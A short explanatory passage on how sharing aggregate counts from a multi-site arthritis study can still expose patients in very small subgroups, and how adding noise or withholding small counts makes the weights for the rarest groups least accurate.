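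Sharing only totals does not always protect patients' privacy. If site B of the arthritis study sent the server its counts for a disease by group and label, the counts would show how many of its two Black women had it. A hospital could add noise to the counts or withhold small ones, but the weights for the rarest groups would then be the least accurate.
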